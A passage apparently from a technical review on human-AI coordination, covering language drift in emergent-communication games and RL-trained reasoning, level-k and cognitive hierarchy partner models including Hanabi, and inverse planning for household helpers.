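Guessing would be right 33% of the time. With the large vocabulary, the speaker's messages worked on new pictures, so it hadn't just memorised its training games, but the messages worked with only one listener.

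The small vocabulary allows about 6 × 10¹¹ ten-token messages, and the large one about 10⁴⁷. The listener had learned from 15,000 games, so its responses to nearly all of the larger set are accidental by-products of its training. If it gave each picture a probability of about one third whenever a string was unfamiliar, the speaker would gain nothing from using such strings. Wang and colleagues found that a single listener instead gave one picture a high probability even when none of the message's tokens related to shapes or colours. These test messages came from a speaker that had trained with a single listener, which probably biased the comparison against such listeners. The team's results from changing the listener are better evidence.

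They replaced it with the average of n listeners:

L(t | u) = (1/n) · Σ Lⱼ(t | u)

where t is a picture, u is the message and Lⱼ is the j-th listener. Each one learned from different games and started from different random values, and each reached at least 92% accuracy on ordinary captions. The listeners therefore agree about "red circle" but tend to disagree about a nonsense string. With 30 listeners, a string that fools only one of them adds at most 1/30 to the target's average probability, so the speaker does better with words that they all learned from captions. As n grew from 1 to 30, the gap between training and held-out listeners closed, and the share of relevant tokens rose from 1% to 48%.

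The team also tried dropout, a substitute that takes less computation. It runs one listener 30 times, each time with a different random tenth of its units switched off, and averages the results. Dropout left the listener just as certain about nonsense and did not close the gap, and higher dropout rates didn't help. The 30 versions share one set of weights learned from one set of games, so they probably make the same mistakes about unfamiliar strings.

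Even with the ensemble, about half the tokens were unrelated to the pictures, and the speaker often repeated relevant words instead of forming a phrase. Wang and colleagues did not test any speaker with people.

### Remedies and what they leave

The simplest precaution is to train the listener on human descriptions and then freeze it, so that the pair cannot develop a private code. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers with a frozen listener, success with people rose by 6, 5 and 1 points for three of them and fell by 3 for the fourth. A speaker can still exploit a frozen listener's existing errors, as happened in the study by Wang and colleagues, and all three kinds of drift remain possible. Freezing the speaker prevents its language from drifting but also prevents the speaker from improving. In the translation game, this kept the English score at 27.2 but limited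 the German score to 22.4, while other methods reached about 28.

Many designers also penalise the speaker for leaving the language model it started from. If π₀ is the original model and π the current speaker, each message u about object o earns

reward − β · log( π(u | o) / π₀(u | o) )

where β here sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far π has moved from π₀. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* reports what happened without this term: descriptions shrank to one or two tokens while the reward on new images went on rising. The penalty works mainly against structural drift. In the cartoon game, it raised the average log-probability of a message from −442 to −12, close to the captioning model's −9, yet people still did 9 points worse than with the captioning model itself. A large β also preserves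 the original model's faults, such as wordiness.

Lee and colleagues used a related term that rewards messages for being probable English. The English score recovered from 12.4 to 21.6 with a language model trained on Wikipedia text, and reached 25.1 with one trained on picture captions. But these language models score messages without access to the picture, so a fluent sentence can score well without describing it. The messages contained many common words and stray quotation marks.

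Visual grounding addresses that weakness. A further network, trained to match captions with photographs, scores how well the English message identifies the right photograph, and the speaker's reward becomes

log p(German | English) + β₁ · log p(English) + β₂ · log p(photograph | English)

This raised the two English scores to 23.7 and 26.2 without harming the German, and the researchers found no more substitutions like "punk". Grounding helped little without the language-model term (14.2). The method needs a picture for every training message, so it does not suit talk about plans or reasons. It also does not prevent pragmatic drift, since a drifted message such as "Mike has a hat" is still good English and true of the target.

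Where no pictures are available, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, propose a cycle of short training phases that begins with a speaker and listener already trained on human language:

1. Copy both, and call the copies teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for a limited number of steps.
3. Have the teacher speaker write messages for many training scenes, and train the original speaker to imitate them, again for a limited number of steps.
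4. Let the original listener adapt to its updated speaker, then return to step 1.

The idea is that a short imitation phase passes on the regular parts of the teacher's language and loses many of its quirks. After most imitation phases, the student's English was more probable than its teacher's. In the translation game, plain reward training gained 11.3 German points and lost 10.2 English points, while the cycle gained 12.6 German points and lost no English. Another method, mixing the original human translations into training, could match the cycle's result in German or in English, but not both at once.

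The cycle takes extra computation, and the designer must tune the length of each phase. It also has to continue for as long as the agent is trained on the reward. When Lu and colleagues stopped it early and carried on with ordinary training, the English score began to fall at once. The messages became more fluent, but a separate network was no better at finding the right picture from them, and rare words still drifted. Semantic drift is therefore the main risk that remains in their results. They did not test pragmatic drift, because no people took part.

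An ensemble requires the designer to train 30 listeners, run them all at every step and find enough human descriptions to give them different data. Listeners trained on the same kind of data may also share a misreading that people don't have. The benefit may also depend on keeping the listeners frozen. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) trained a speaker on human colour names and then had it play games with 1, 5 or 30 listeners in turn, all of which kept learning. The average distance between the speaker's typical colour for a word and the human one rose from 39.7 with one listener to 49.2 with 30. Showing the speaker rare colour words more often before the games reduced the distance to about 27 to 29, however many listeners there were.

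Another approach freezes the language model and uses the reward only to train the rule for choosing among its proposals. The speaker in the last row of the cartoon-game table worked this way, choosing from 20 captions proposed by a captioning model. It did best with people, but it can only say what the captioning model proposes, and a general-purpose language model may propose nothing useful for the task.

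### Held-out listeners as an alarm

A listener that took no part in training can reveal some drift in the speaker's language, but it cannot improve the speaker. In the study by Wang and colleagues, a developer would have noticed the drop from 94% to 36% at once. The picture-description study that used estimated gaze shows when this check fails. The researchers trained speakers with listeners built on one model, Molmo, then tested those speakers with a different model, Qwen2.5-VL, and with 586 people who heard each description and clicked on the object.

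| Speaker | Average words | Success with the held-out model | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.4 | 46% | 75% |
| Rewarded for words up to the listener's first correct point | 2.0 | 46% | 67% |
| Same reward, with a listener that estimates human gaze | 4.2 | 54% | 73% |
| Rewarded for final success only | 18.1 | 62% | 86% |

The held-out model had to draw a box around the object, which is harder than clicking on it, so only changes within a column are comparable. In the second row, people did 8 points worse than before training, while the held-out model's score didn't change. In the third, the model's success rose by 8 points and people's fell by 2. Both listeners are large vision-language models, and they may be able to use cues that people miss. The researchers note that ordinary Molmo can even follow coordinates. A fall in the held-out score is therefore a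 good reason to stop training, but a rise doesn't show that people will understand. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes training for short messages that people do follow, so brevity alone isn't the problem.

### Drift without a listener

Most research on drift in 2026 is about the reasoning a language model writes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes its reasoning and then an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The program does not score the reasoning, and no second player has to act on it, so the results below apply to messages for a listener only by analogy.

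Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the KL divergence between the reasoning and answers that people would write and those that the model writes, averaged over questions. They proved three theorems:

- Training can raise the reward at every stage and still carry the model arbitrarily far from human language.
- Supervised training on a fixed set of texts has a finite limit on drift.
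- Whatever cap a developer puts on drift, some looser cap allows a higher expected reward.

The first theorem shows that unlimited drift is possible, not that it is likely. The definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning, so the third theorem does not prove that readable reasoning reduces accuracy. People sometimes answer wrongly, so a model that reasons in perfect English and never makes a mistake has infinite drift by this measure. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the answers alone can produce this result, but argue that if the same reasoning now leads to a different answer, its meaning has changed. That is plausible for a text whose stated steps lead to a wrong answer, but less so for a model that has stopped making slips.

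Sullivan and Koller measured readability more directly in their experiments. They trained three small language models on school mathematics problems, either with verifiable rewards or by imitating worked solutions. Three other models then read part of each solution, without the problem, and guessed its final answer. For the Llama and Gemma models, the reasoning was harder to follow after reward training than after imitation, even when both versions were about equally accurate. There was almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems and mostly had to learn to stop after its answer. The results fit the hypothesis they set out to test, that drift arises when a model must discover new ways of reasoning. However, the experiments used only three models and one set of problems, so some other difference between Qwen and the other two could explain the pattern.

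Llama and Gemma models from separate reward-trained runs were also worse at following one another's reasoning than imitation-trained models were. A second copy of an agent, even one trained the same way, may therefore be a poor substitute for a human reader.

Odd wording that appears after reinforcement learning may come from earlier training rather than from the reward. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait", which reasoning models often write before checking a step. In 17 of 18 reward-trained models whose starting versions lacked the habit, the word stayed rare while accuracy rose. Another model, OLMo-3, began using the word after training on data that included written-out reasoning, and reinforcement learning then raised its rate from about 5 to 13 per thousand tokens. To find out what the reward changed, a developer therefore needs a sample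 of the model's language from just before reinforcement learning.

Legibility results can also depend on who judges the text. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers tested legibility with weaker models, AI judges or human readers. Kou and colleagues found that a language-model judge could reverse a trend seen in human labels.

### A check that includes people

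For an agent that will speak to people, the test of understandable language is whether a person picks the right object. The studies above suggest the following procedure:

1. Before reward training, save the starting speaker and have it describe several hundred scenes that training will not use. Set aside at least two listeners, preferably built on different models and trained on different human data.
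2. During training, plot success with the training listener and with the held-out listeners, the probability of the messages under an untouched language model, and their probability given the target. A fall in fluency points to structural drift, and a poorer fit with the target to semantic drift. If the training listener improves while the held-out ones do not, stop and inspect the messages.
3. At several points in training, and not only at the end, give people messages from the current speaker, the starting speaker and human writers for the same scenes. Mix the sources and use new participants each time, so that nobody learns one speaker's habits.
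4. Collect enough answers to detect a loss that would matter. With 400 independent answers per speaker and success near 80%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two speakers is about 5.5 points. Halving it takes four times as many answers.
5. Ask a second group to mark every object that each message truthfully describes. If a message fits several objects and people choose among them at random, but the training listener reliably finds the target, the agent is relying on a meaning that people do not share.
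6. Choose the remedy by the commonest failure. For broken grammar, strengthen the penalty for leaving the original model. For false descriptions, add grounding or more varied frozen listeners. For true messages that people misread, refit the listener to the choices that people made in step 3, then repeat the test with new scenes and new people.

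## Building partners that reason only a few steps about others: level-k and cognitive hierarchy models

A rescuer choosing between two rooms wants to know where their partner will go, but the partner's choice depends on where they expect the rescuer to go. The two could reason about each other's expectations forever, but level-k models assume that people stop after a few steps. A level-0 player follows a simple rule and doesn't consider the other player. A level-1 player makes the best response to a level-0 player, a level-2 player makes the best response to a level-1 player, and so on. The RSA model limits similar reasoning in language by starting from a literal listener.

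Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, trace the approach to work in experimental economics by Stahl and Wilson (1994) and Nagel (1995). In the original version, a level-2 player is certain that everyone else is at level 1. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, replaced this certainty with a mixture. In their cognitive hierarchy model, the share of people who reason k steps follows a Poisson distribution,

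f(k) = e^(−τ) · τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. A level-k player knows the relative sizes of the lower levels but thinks that nobody else reasons as far as they do. They therefore expect to meet a player of a lower level h with probability

g_k(h) = f(h) / [ f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k − 1) ]

Camerer and colleagues defend this assumption by citing the limits of working memory and evidence that people overrate their own skill relative to others.

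### Two rescuers and two rooms

Suppose room A holds 10 victims and room B holds 6. Two rescuers each choose a room at the same time and cannot talk. They save all 16 victims if they choose different rooms, but only the victims in the chosen room if they choose the same one. Let p be the probability that the partner goes to A. Then going to A saves 10p + 16(1 − p) = 16 − 6p victims on average, and going to B saves 16p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 10p. A is better when p is below 0.625, and B is better when p is above it.

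A level-0 player picks a room at random. A level-1 player assumes its partner is level 0 and goes to A, because the pair then saves 13 victims on average, compared with 11 if it goes to B. A level-2 player expects its partner to choose A, so it goes to B. Two level-1 players both go to A and save 10 victims, two level-2 players both go to B and save 6, and a level-1 player and a level-2 player together save all 16.

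In a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5, the level-2 player expects a level-0 partner with probability 0.4 and a level-1 partner with probability 0.6, so p = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. B is still better, but by 14 victims to 11.2 instead of 16 to 10 under level-k. At higher levels, the two models can lead to different choices.

| Level | Level-k: p | Level-k: choice | Cognitive hierarchy: p | Cognitive hierarchy: choice |
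|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | A | 0.50 | A |
| 2 | 1.00 | B | 0.80 | B |
| 3 | 0.00 | A | 0.55 | A |
| 4 | 1.00 | B | 0.61 | A |

Level-k players alternate forever. Camerer and colleagues object to the same pattern in a game where firms decide whether to enter a market, because level-k predicts a single jump in entry as demand grows, while real entry rises smoothly. They concede that level-k and cognitive hierarchy models fit most data about equally well.

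In the cognitive hierarchy, about 62% of the whole population goes to A, which is almost exactly the share at which the two rooms are equally good. An agent paired with a random member of this population can expect about 12.2 victims whichever room it chooses. To get closer to 16, it has to find out what kind of person it is working with. Li, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Decision making in dynamic and interactive environments based on cognitive hierarchy theory*, describe an automated car that does this by keeping a probability for each level the other driver might have and updating these probabilities as the driver moves. They tested it only in simulation.

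Whether partners work best when their levels differ by one, as *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) proposes, depends on the task. The proposal holds in the room task because the rescuers must do different things. It fails in the stag hunt, a game in which each player earns 1 if both take a risky option, 0 for taking it alone, and a fixed amount x for playing safe. A level-1 player assumes its partner acts at random, so it takes the risk whenever x is below 0.5, and every higher level does the same. Two level-1 players therefore coordinate well even though their levels are equal.

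### How many steps people take

The best-known evidence comes from a guessing game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the person closest to two thirds of the average wins. If level 0 averages 50, level 1 guesses 33. Level 2 guesses 22 in the level-k model, or about 27 in a cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5. Unlimited reasoning leads to 0, but groups usually average between 20 and 35.

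Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 sets of results from such games and found a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.3. The estimate was 1.0 for a group of chief executives, 1.1 for a group of 80-year-olds, 3.0 for students at Caltech and 3.7 for game theorists. In 60 games of other kinds, the median was 1.55, and half of the estimates lay between 0.98 and 2.21. These figures support the common summary that people reason one or two steps, but a single value of τ would not describe both a game theorist and an average member of the public.

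Most of these experiments record how people play a game once, without feedback, so *Cognitive Hierarchy*, a follow-up to the 2004 paper, limits the model to one-shot games and the opening of repeated ones. When the same group plays the guessing game several times, its average guess moves close to 0. A partner with a fixed level is therefore a better model of a stranger in the first round than of a teammate in the tenth. It is also unclear whether a person has the same level in every game. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) cites several experiments in which people's levels were surprisingly stable from game to game, but also calls it reasonable to expect a game's structure to affect how deeply people think.

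There is less evidence from cooperative games, and it is less favourable. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (Krafft, Baker and colleagues, 2016) used answers from an earlier experiment in which a butcher and a baker could make hot dogs together or sell their own goods separately. Hot dogs paid slightly more on a good day, but a merchant who tried to make them alone earned nothing. Participants knew that it was a good day, and the experimenters varied what each merchant knew about the other's knowledge.

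A level-k merchant either always cooperates or never does, which was too extreme to match how participants behaved. Participants also cooperated about equally often at two different depths of shared knowledge. No version of step-by-step reasoning that the team tried could reproduce this without making its other predictions worse. The model that fitted best was based on common belief, and it assumes that people cooperate with a probability equal to their confidence that both sides share the belief. The comparison rests on only four averages, and the team chose some details of the set-up because they improved the fit.

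### Training one level after another

To turn the theory into training partners, a designer can proceed as follows:

1. Choose a level-0 policy π₀, such as random moves or a fixed routine.
2. Train π₁ by reinforcement learning as a best response to π₀.
3. Train each further level with the level below it. For a cognitive hierarchy, draw the partner for each game from all lower levels, with the probabilities g_k(h).
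4. Stop at the chosen depth. The lower levels stand in for people, and the agent that will meet real people is a best response to one or more of them.

The designer can make the simulated partners less rigid by replacing exact best responses with noisy ones. Wright and Leyton-Brown compared three models of this family and found that a noisy cognitive hierarchy model predicted human play best.

Levels can train one after another, with each level frozen before the next one starts, or all at once, with each level regularly fetching the latest copy of its partner. This choice made a large difference in Hanabi.

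### Five levels in Hanabi

In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The deck has five colours and five ranks, and the players try to build one pile per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each correctly played card earns a point, so the maximum score is 25. On their turn, a player can play a card, discard one to recover a token, or use a token to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every card of that kind in the partner's hand, for example "your first and fourth cards are 1s". The players share three lives and lose one whenever someone plays a card out of order. If they lose all three, the game ends and they score zero under the scoring used here.

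Because hints are scarce, good players infer more from them than their literal meaning. If a partner points out a single card, that card is probably safe to play. Agents trained by self-play develop many such conventions, most of them arbitrary.

Starting from a random level 0 should prevent this. A random player's hints are true, but the choice of hint means nothing, so level 1 can learn only to act on the stated facts. Level 2, whose partner acts on those facts, learns which ones are worth giving. Level 3 can then learn that a hint usually has a purpose.

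In an unsuccessful first attempt in 2020, the team that devised the lever game trained ten levels of Hanabi agents one after another. Agents from separate runs never averaged more than 7 points together, and even-numbered levels did worse than the odd-numbered levels on either side of them. A five-level cognitive hierarchy never scored more than 3 points, and the team judged the method unsuitable for the game.

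*K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) tried again with two players and five levels. The researchers trained one hierarchy a level at a time, with 24 hours for each level, and another with all five levels learning together for 24 hours in total. They also trained a final agent alongside the second hierarchy as a best response to all of its levels, mostly the top two. To estimate how well the agents would play with people, they paired them with a player cloned from 208,974 online games. A later section examines this kind of test.

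| Training method | Cross-play score | Score with the clone of human players |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 21.8 | 8.6 |
| Level-k, one level after another | 17.2 | 13.0 |
| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.1 | 15.9 |
| Level-k at once, plus a best response to all levels | 23.3 | 16.6 |

The sequential agents had learned the quirks of one frozen partner. A level-5 agent scored 22.8 with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but 17.0 with level-4 agents from other runs, and it lost all its lives in about 20% of those games, compared with 0.4% with its training partner. When the levels trained together, the same change of partner lowered the score only from 23.5 to 23.2. Cui and colleagues explain that a partner that is still learning plays in many different ways, and at first almost randomly, so the level above it meets more situations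 and has less chance to develop private conventions based on its partner's moves.

The agents' success doesn't show that people reason in levels. If the levels described human players, who typically take one or two steps, an agent at level 2 or 3 should score best with them. But the score with the clone rose from 10.0 at level 2 to 13.4 at level 3 and kept rising up to level 5. The cognitive hierarchy, which Camerer and colleagues designed to describe people better, also did worse than plain level-k. According to Cui and colleagues, its agents spent most of their training with low-level partners, whose hints were unreliable. In this study the levels worked as a training sequence that discourages private codes. The agents scored 23 points in cross-play but under 17 with the clone, which suggests that human players also use conventions the agents never learned.

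### Leading and following

A random level 0 leaves out conventions, but people bring many to a task. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) puts them into level 0. It compares the problem to that of two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others, and have to find the best one they share.

Each level-0 agent is rigid and follows only the convention it learned in self-play. Each level-1 agent can follow several conventions, but not all of them. To set these limits, the team ranked the level-0 agents by self-play score and picked reference agents at evenly spaced points along the ranking. Each level-1 agent trained only with level-0 agents that scored no higher than its reference agent. The final agent trained with both rigid and flexible partners, without knowing which kind it had.

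The team tested it in a game of matching choices and in a task where two players must meet at one of several landmarks. When some landmarks were worth more than others, the agent first headed for the most valuable one and met its partner there if the partner followed. Otherwise it tried the next most valuable, and it eventually gave way to a rigid partner.

The researchers scored each agent as a percentage of the best result possible with its partner. With flexible partners and conventions of unequal value, ConventionPlay scored 75% in the matching game, compared with 65% for an agent trained only with rigid partners and 59% for a two-level version of Cui and colleagues' method. In the landmark task, the same three agents scored 89%, 79% and 81%. When all conventions were worth the same, leading brought little or no benefit. In the matching game with unequal values, two copies of the ConventionPlay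 agent scored only 60% together, compared with 92% for Cui and colleagues' method, perhaps because both copies tried to lead. The study had no human participants, so it did not test whether people would follow the agent's lead.

In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) tested a similar hierarchy with people. In their version of Overcooked, two chefs must settle on the same one of three salads without talking, and each must supply one ingredient. Level-0 agents are hand-written and have fixed habits. The level-1 agent learned to wait, and committed to a recipe after its level-0 partner in 85.5% of games. The level-2 agent, which trained with these cautious partners, learned to choose first. It did so in 79.6% of games, and its partner usually followed. It succeeded 82% of the time with unfamiliar level-1 partners, compared with 63% for the same kind of agent trained only with level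 0.

In the trial, 25 people each played ten games with the level-2 agent and ten with PACE, an agent trained only with fixed partners. They delivered the dish in 79.6% of games with the level-2 agent and 52.0% with PACE (p = .024). This is encouraging, but the agents also differed in their learning method. In simulation, PACE did as well as the level-2 agent once it had also trained with level-1 partners, but the trial did not include that version. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of the levels from that of the algorithm.

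### Partners that learn from remembered outcomes

Level-k theory describes how people who already know the payoffs respond to a partner, but in many joint tasks people have to learn the payoffs as they go. *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) therefore combines levels of reasoning with instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling similar past decisions and their outcomes.

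Each memory, or instance, holds a situation, an action and its outcome. The value of an action a is a weighted average of the remembered outcomes uᵢ:

V(a) = Σ Pᵢ · uᵢ, with Pᵢ = exp(Aᵢ / T) / Σ exp(Aⱼ / T)

The activation Aᵢ determines how easily memory i comes to mind, and T controls how strongly the most active memories dominate. Activation has three parts:

Aᵢ = ln Σ (t − tᵢ)^(−d) + similarity to the present situation + random noise

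The sum runs over the times tᵢ at which the person had that experience, t is the present time, and d is the rate of decay. If we ignore similarity and noise and use the standard settings d = 0.5 and T = 0.35, a memory from four trials ago has about one seventh the weight of one from the previous trial.

In the team's rescue task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms, which differ in size, distance and fire. The players must learn from the results how these features affect the number of victims they save. The 90 trials are divided equally into three types. In "individual" trials, one room is best whatever the partner does. In "together" trials, the pair should share a room so that the firefighter can hold back the fire for the medic. In "separate" trials, they should choose different rooms.

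The level-1 partner remembers only its own room and the joint result, while the level-2 partner remembers both players' rooms. The level-2 partner runs a copy of the level-1 model to predict where its partner will go, picks the best room given that prediction, and corrects the copy after each trial with the partner's actual choice. In simulations, pairs with different levels did better than pairs with the same level, especially on separate trials.

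The researchers then recruited 240 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed data from 194 after excluding inattentive participants. Each person worked with one type of partner. The scores below run from 0, the worst possible result on a trial, to 1, the best.

| Partner | Average score with people |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.54 |
| Level 1 | 0.65 |
| Level 2 | 0.64 |
| Optimal | 0.86 |

Level 2 had no advantage over level 1. The estimated difference was −0.009, with a standard error of 0.008 (p = .246). The regression treats all 17,460 trials as independent although each person contributed 90, so the true uncertainty is larger. The optimal partner's score shows there was plenty of room for improvement.

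The team hid the partner's movements from participants to keep them at level 1. This should have favoured the level-2 partner, but it also meant the experiment did not test how people respond to a partner's visible choices. Participants' bonuses depended only on individual trials, so they had no financial reason to work out the others.

Poor prediction is the most likely cause of the result. With its standard settings, the level-1 model matched at most 65% of people's choices, where guessing would match 50%. In the two-room example, that accuracy gives a level-2 partner little advantage. If a person goes to A 65% of the time, a level-2 partner that always goes to B averages 12.5 victims, and a level-1 partner that always goes to A averages 12.1. If the person goes to A 80% of the time, the averages are 14 and 11.2.

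Seow and colleagues raised the match to 80% by the fifth of 30 blocks by fitting five parameters to each person (decay, T and the weights of the three room features). They measured the match on the same choices they used for fitting, so the model would probably predict new choices less well. When they replayed people's recorded choices with fitted level-2 partners, these partners gained an advantage over unfitted ones on separate trials, and the advantage grew over the session. This recovered advantage is simulated, because the recorded choices could not change in response to the new partner. The fitted settings also came from a session that the partner would not yet have seen in real use. Seow and colleagues also suggest that some people may have reasoned beyond level 1 even though they couldn't see their partner.

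### The choice of level 0

Every level depends on the one below, so a mistake in level 0 affects the whole hierarchy. Most researchers let level 0 choose at random, which Camerer and colleagues themselves called a placeholder. In the room task, levels 1 and 2 make the same choices as they would with a random level 0, as long as level 0 goes to A less than 62.5% of the time. Above that, level 1 goes to B and level 2 goes to A. An agent trained as level 2 with a random level 0 would still go to B, meet level-1 people there and save 6 victims instead of 16.

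People might well lean that far. Wright and Leyton-Brown searched for a better level 0 using 13,863 choices from 142 games. Their recommended version favours actions with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest outcome, or the best result if both players do the same thing. This version substantially improved the predictions of all three models they tested. In the room task, two of these criteria favour A and the other two don't distinguish between the rooms.

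The choice of level 0 also changes how deeply people appear to reason. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that 37% of players were at level 0 when they modelled it as random choice, and 65% when they used a more detailed version of their rules. Some of what earlier estimates counted as deeper reasoning may therefore have been simple behaviour that a random level 0 could not describe.

The choice of level-0 behavior sometimes makes little difference. *General Social Agents* (2025) discusses a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels and earn a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other. Level-0 players ask for 20 in one model and pick at random in another. If the bonus is 20 shekels, level-1 players ask for 19 in both models.

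In other tasks, a random level 0 gives the higher levels no reason to prefer one action over another. With ten identical levers, every lever is an equally good response to a random partner. If level 1 picks one arbitrarily, agents from separate runs will usually pick different levers. If it chooses at random among equally good options, so does every level above it. People might do better by picking the first lever or one in the middle, but a designer can't derive such habits from the payoffs.

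Direct measurements of level 0 have given conflicting results. Wright and Leyton-Brown describe one experiment in which the choices people made in the guessing game before they had time to think did not differ significantly from random. In another, teammates sent each other written arguments for their choices, and the starting points of those arguments were clearly not random. A third study compared three games with equivalent options and rejected the idea that the same level 0 and the same mix of levels could explain all three.

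A level 0 that works in one task may therefore fail in another, so it is safest to base level 0 on people's first choices in the task itself. In the room task, the designer could use 400 first choices to estimate the share of people going to A to within about 5 percentage points. If that range includes 62.5%, the designer should train the agent with partners from both versions of the hierarchy.

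## Building partners that plan towards goals in household and kitchen tasks

In the two-room rescue task, an agent learns its partner's choice as soon as the partner makes it. Setting a table, by contrast, takes dozens of actions, and each only hints at the person's goal. A simulated partner for such a task therefore needs a goal that the agent cannot see and a planner that turns the goal into actions. An agent can also use the planner in reverse to work out which goal would make the person's actions sensible. This is called inverse planning, and Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum's *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009) presents it as an account of how people understand one another.

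Papers on household and kitchen tasks use planners to play the human and inverse planners to help a partner by inferring its goal, and they often treat both as modelling people. The first use should be judged by whether the planner behaves like a person, and the second by whether the helper finds the right goal in time, which it may do even with an unrealistic partner. When both players run the same inverse planner, neither plays the human, so a good score shows only that the program coordinates with copies of itself.

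### Inferring a goal from two moves

Under noisy rationality, the probability h(a | s, g) that a person with goal g takes action a in situation s is proportional to exp(β · Q_g(s, a)), where Q_g(s, a) is the value of the action to someone with that goal. A helper that has seen t actions applies Bayes' rule:

P(g | a₁ … a_t) ∝ P(g) · h(a₁ | s₁, g) · … · h(a_t | s_t, g)

Suppose a person is about to set the table or stock the fridge, with equal probability, and at each step can move towards the plates or towards the food. Moving towards the plates is worth 1 more than moving towards the food if the goal is to set the table, and 1 less if the goal is to stock the fridge. Each move towards the plates then multiplies the odds in favour of the table by exp(β).

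| Moves towards the plates, with none towards the food | Probability of the table if β = 2 | Probability of the table if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 62% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 82% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 92% |

If the helper can fetch more plates, doing so saves the person 2 steps when the goal is the table but adds 18 when it is the fridge. Fetching therefore saves steps on average only when the helper is more than 90% sure that the goal is the table. A helper that assumes β = 2 starts fetching after two moves and expects to save an average of 1.6 steps. If the person's real β is 0.5, the helper has a 27% chance of being wrong about the goal, and its help adds an average of 3.4 steps.

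With the correct β of 0.5, the helper would wait until the moves in one direction outnumbered the moves in the other by five. A person with a β this low often moves the wrong way, so reaching that lead takes about 17 moves on average, and much of the task may be over by then. The helper can also treat β as unknown. If it starts by considering 2 and 0.5 equally likely, two moves towards the plates make it 88% sure that the table is the goal, so it waits for more evidence.

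### A simulated person in a simulated home

In *Watch-And-Help*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2021) built a planner to play the human in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of furnished apartments. They define a goal as a list of predicates, which are facts that must be true at the end, with a count for each. For example, "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2" is met when any two plates are on the dinner table. Each goal has two to eight predicates and usually comes from one of five activities, such as washing dishes or putting away groceries.

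The simulated person knows the goal but sees only part of the apartment. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It updates the person's beliefs about where objects are, using whatever is now in view.
2. It chooses which predicate to work on by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many possible sequences of choices and explores the promising ones further.
3. It works backwards from that predicate to a list of actions. To put a plate on the table, the person must be holding one, and to pick one up, they may first have to open a cupboard.
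4. It carries out the first action and starts again.

The program replans at every step, so the simulated person doesn't fetch a plate the helper has already put on the table. Puig and colleagues chose a planner because they expected clones like those of Carroll and colleagues to be unreliable in long tasks where many objects are out of sight. In a separate study, people rated how realistic the recorded behaviour looked, and their ratings of the planner and real players did not differ significantly.

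The helper in this challenge watches the person do the task once in another apartment, and a neural network infers the goal from that demonstration. The main measure is the speed-up,

speed-up = (steps alone / steps with the helper) − 1

so a speed-up of 50% means that a 30-step task takes 20 steps. Helpers that planned did best, provided they had the right goal. A competent helper with a randomly chosen goal often undid the person's work, and the two goals conflicted in 40% of episodes. In a harder test, where each goal combined two activities, the inferred goals were less accurate. The best helper still produced a speed-up of 21%, but the pair finished only 88.6% of tasks within the 250-step limit, while the simulated person finished 95.4% alone.

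*Watch-And-Help* also reports two experiments in which people took the planner's place. Six people each did some of 30 tasks alone and needed slightly fewer steps than the planner, but the difference was not significant (p = .11). Twelve people then completed 90 trials with three types of helper, and the helpers ranked in the same order as they had with the planner.

### When both cooks infer what the other is doing

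*Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020; journal version Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave every player the ability to infer what the others were doing. In a kitchen modelled on Overcooked, two or three cooks prepare a dish without talking. Each cook knows the recipe but not which subtask the others have chosen, such as chopping the lettuce or fetching a plate.

Their method, Bayesian Delegation, considers every way of assigning cooks to subtasks, including those in which two cooks share one. The probability of an assignment A is

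P(A | history) ∝ P(A) · Π exp(β · Q_A(s, a))

where the product runs over every cook's actions so far, and Q_A(s, a) is the value of the action for the subtask that A gives that cook. The starting probability P(A) is zero if a subtask cannot begin yet, and it is higher for subtasks that the cooks can finish quickly.

Each cook then acts on the most probable assignment. If that assignment gives the cooks different subtasks, each chooses the best response to a simple level-0 model of the other. If they share a subtask, each works out the best joint plan, as if one planner controlled both cooks, and carries out its own part.

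Wang and colleagues compared the full method with simpler versions in nine combinations of kitchen and recipe. They scored the methods by the average number of steps needed to finish the dish, with a limit of 100.

| Cook's method | Two cooks with the same method | Cooks with different methods |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 48.3 |
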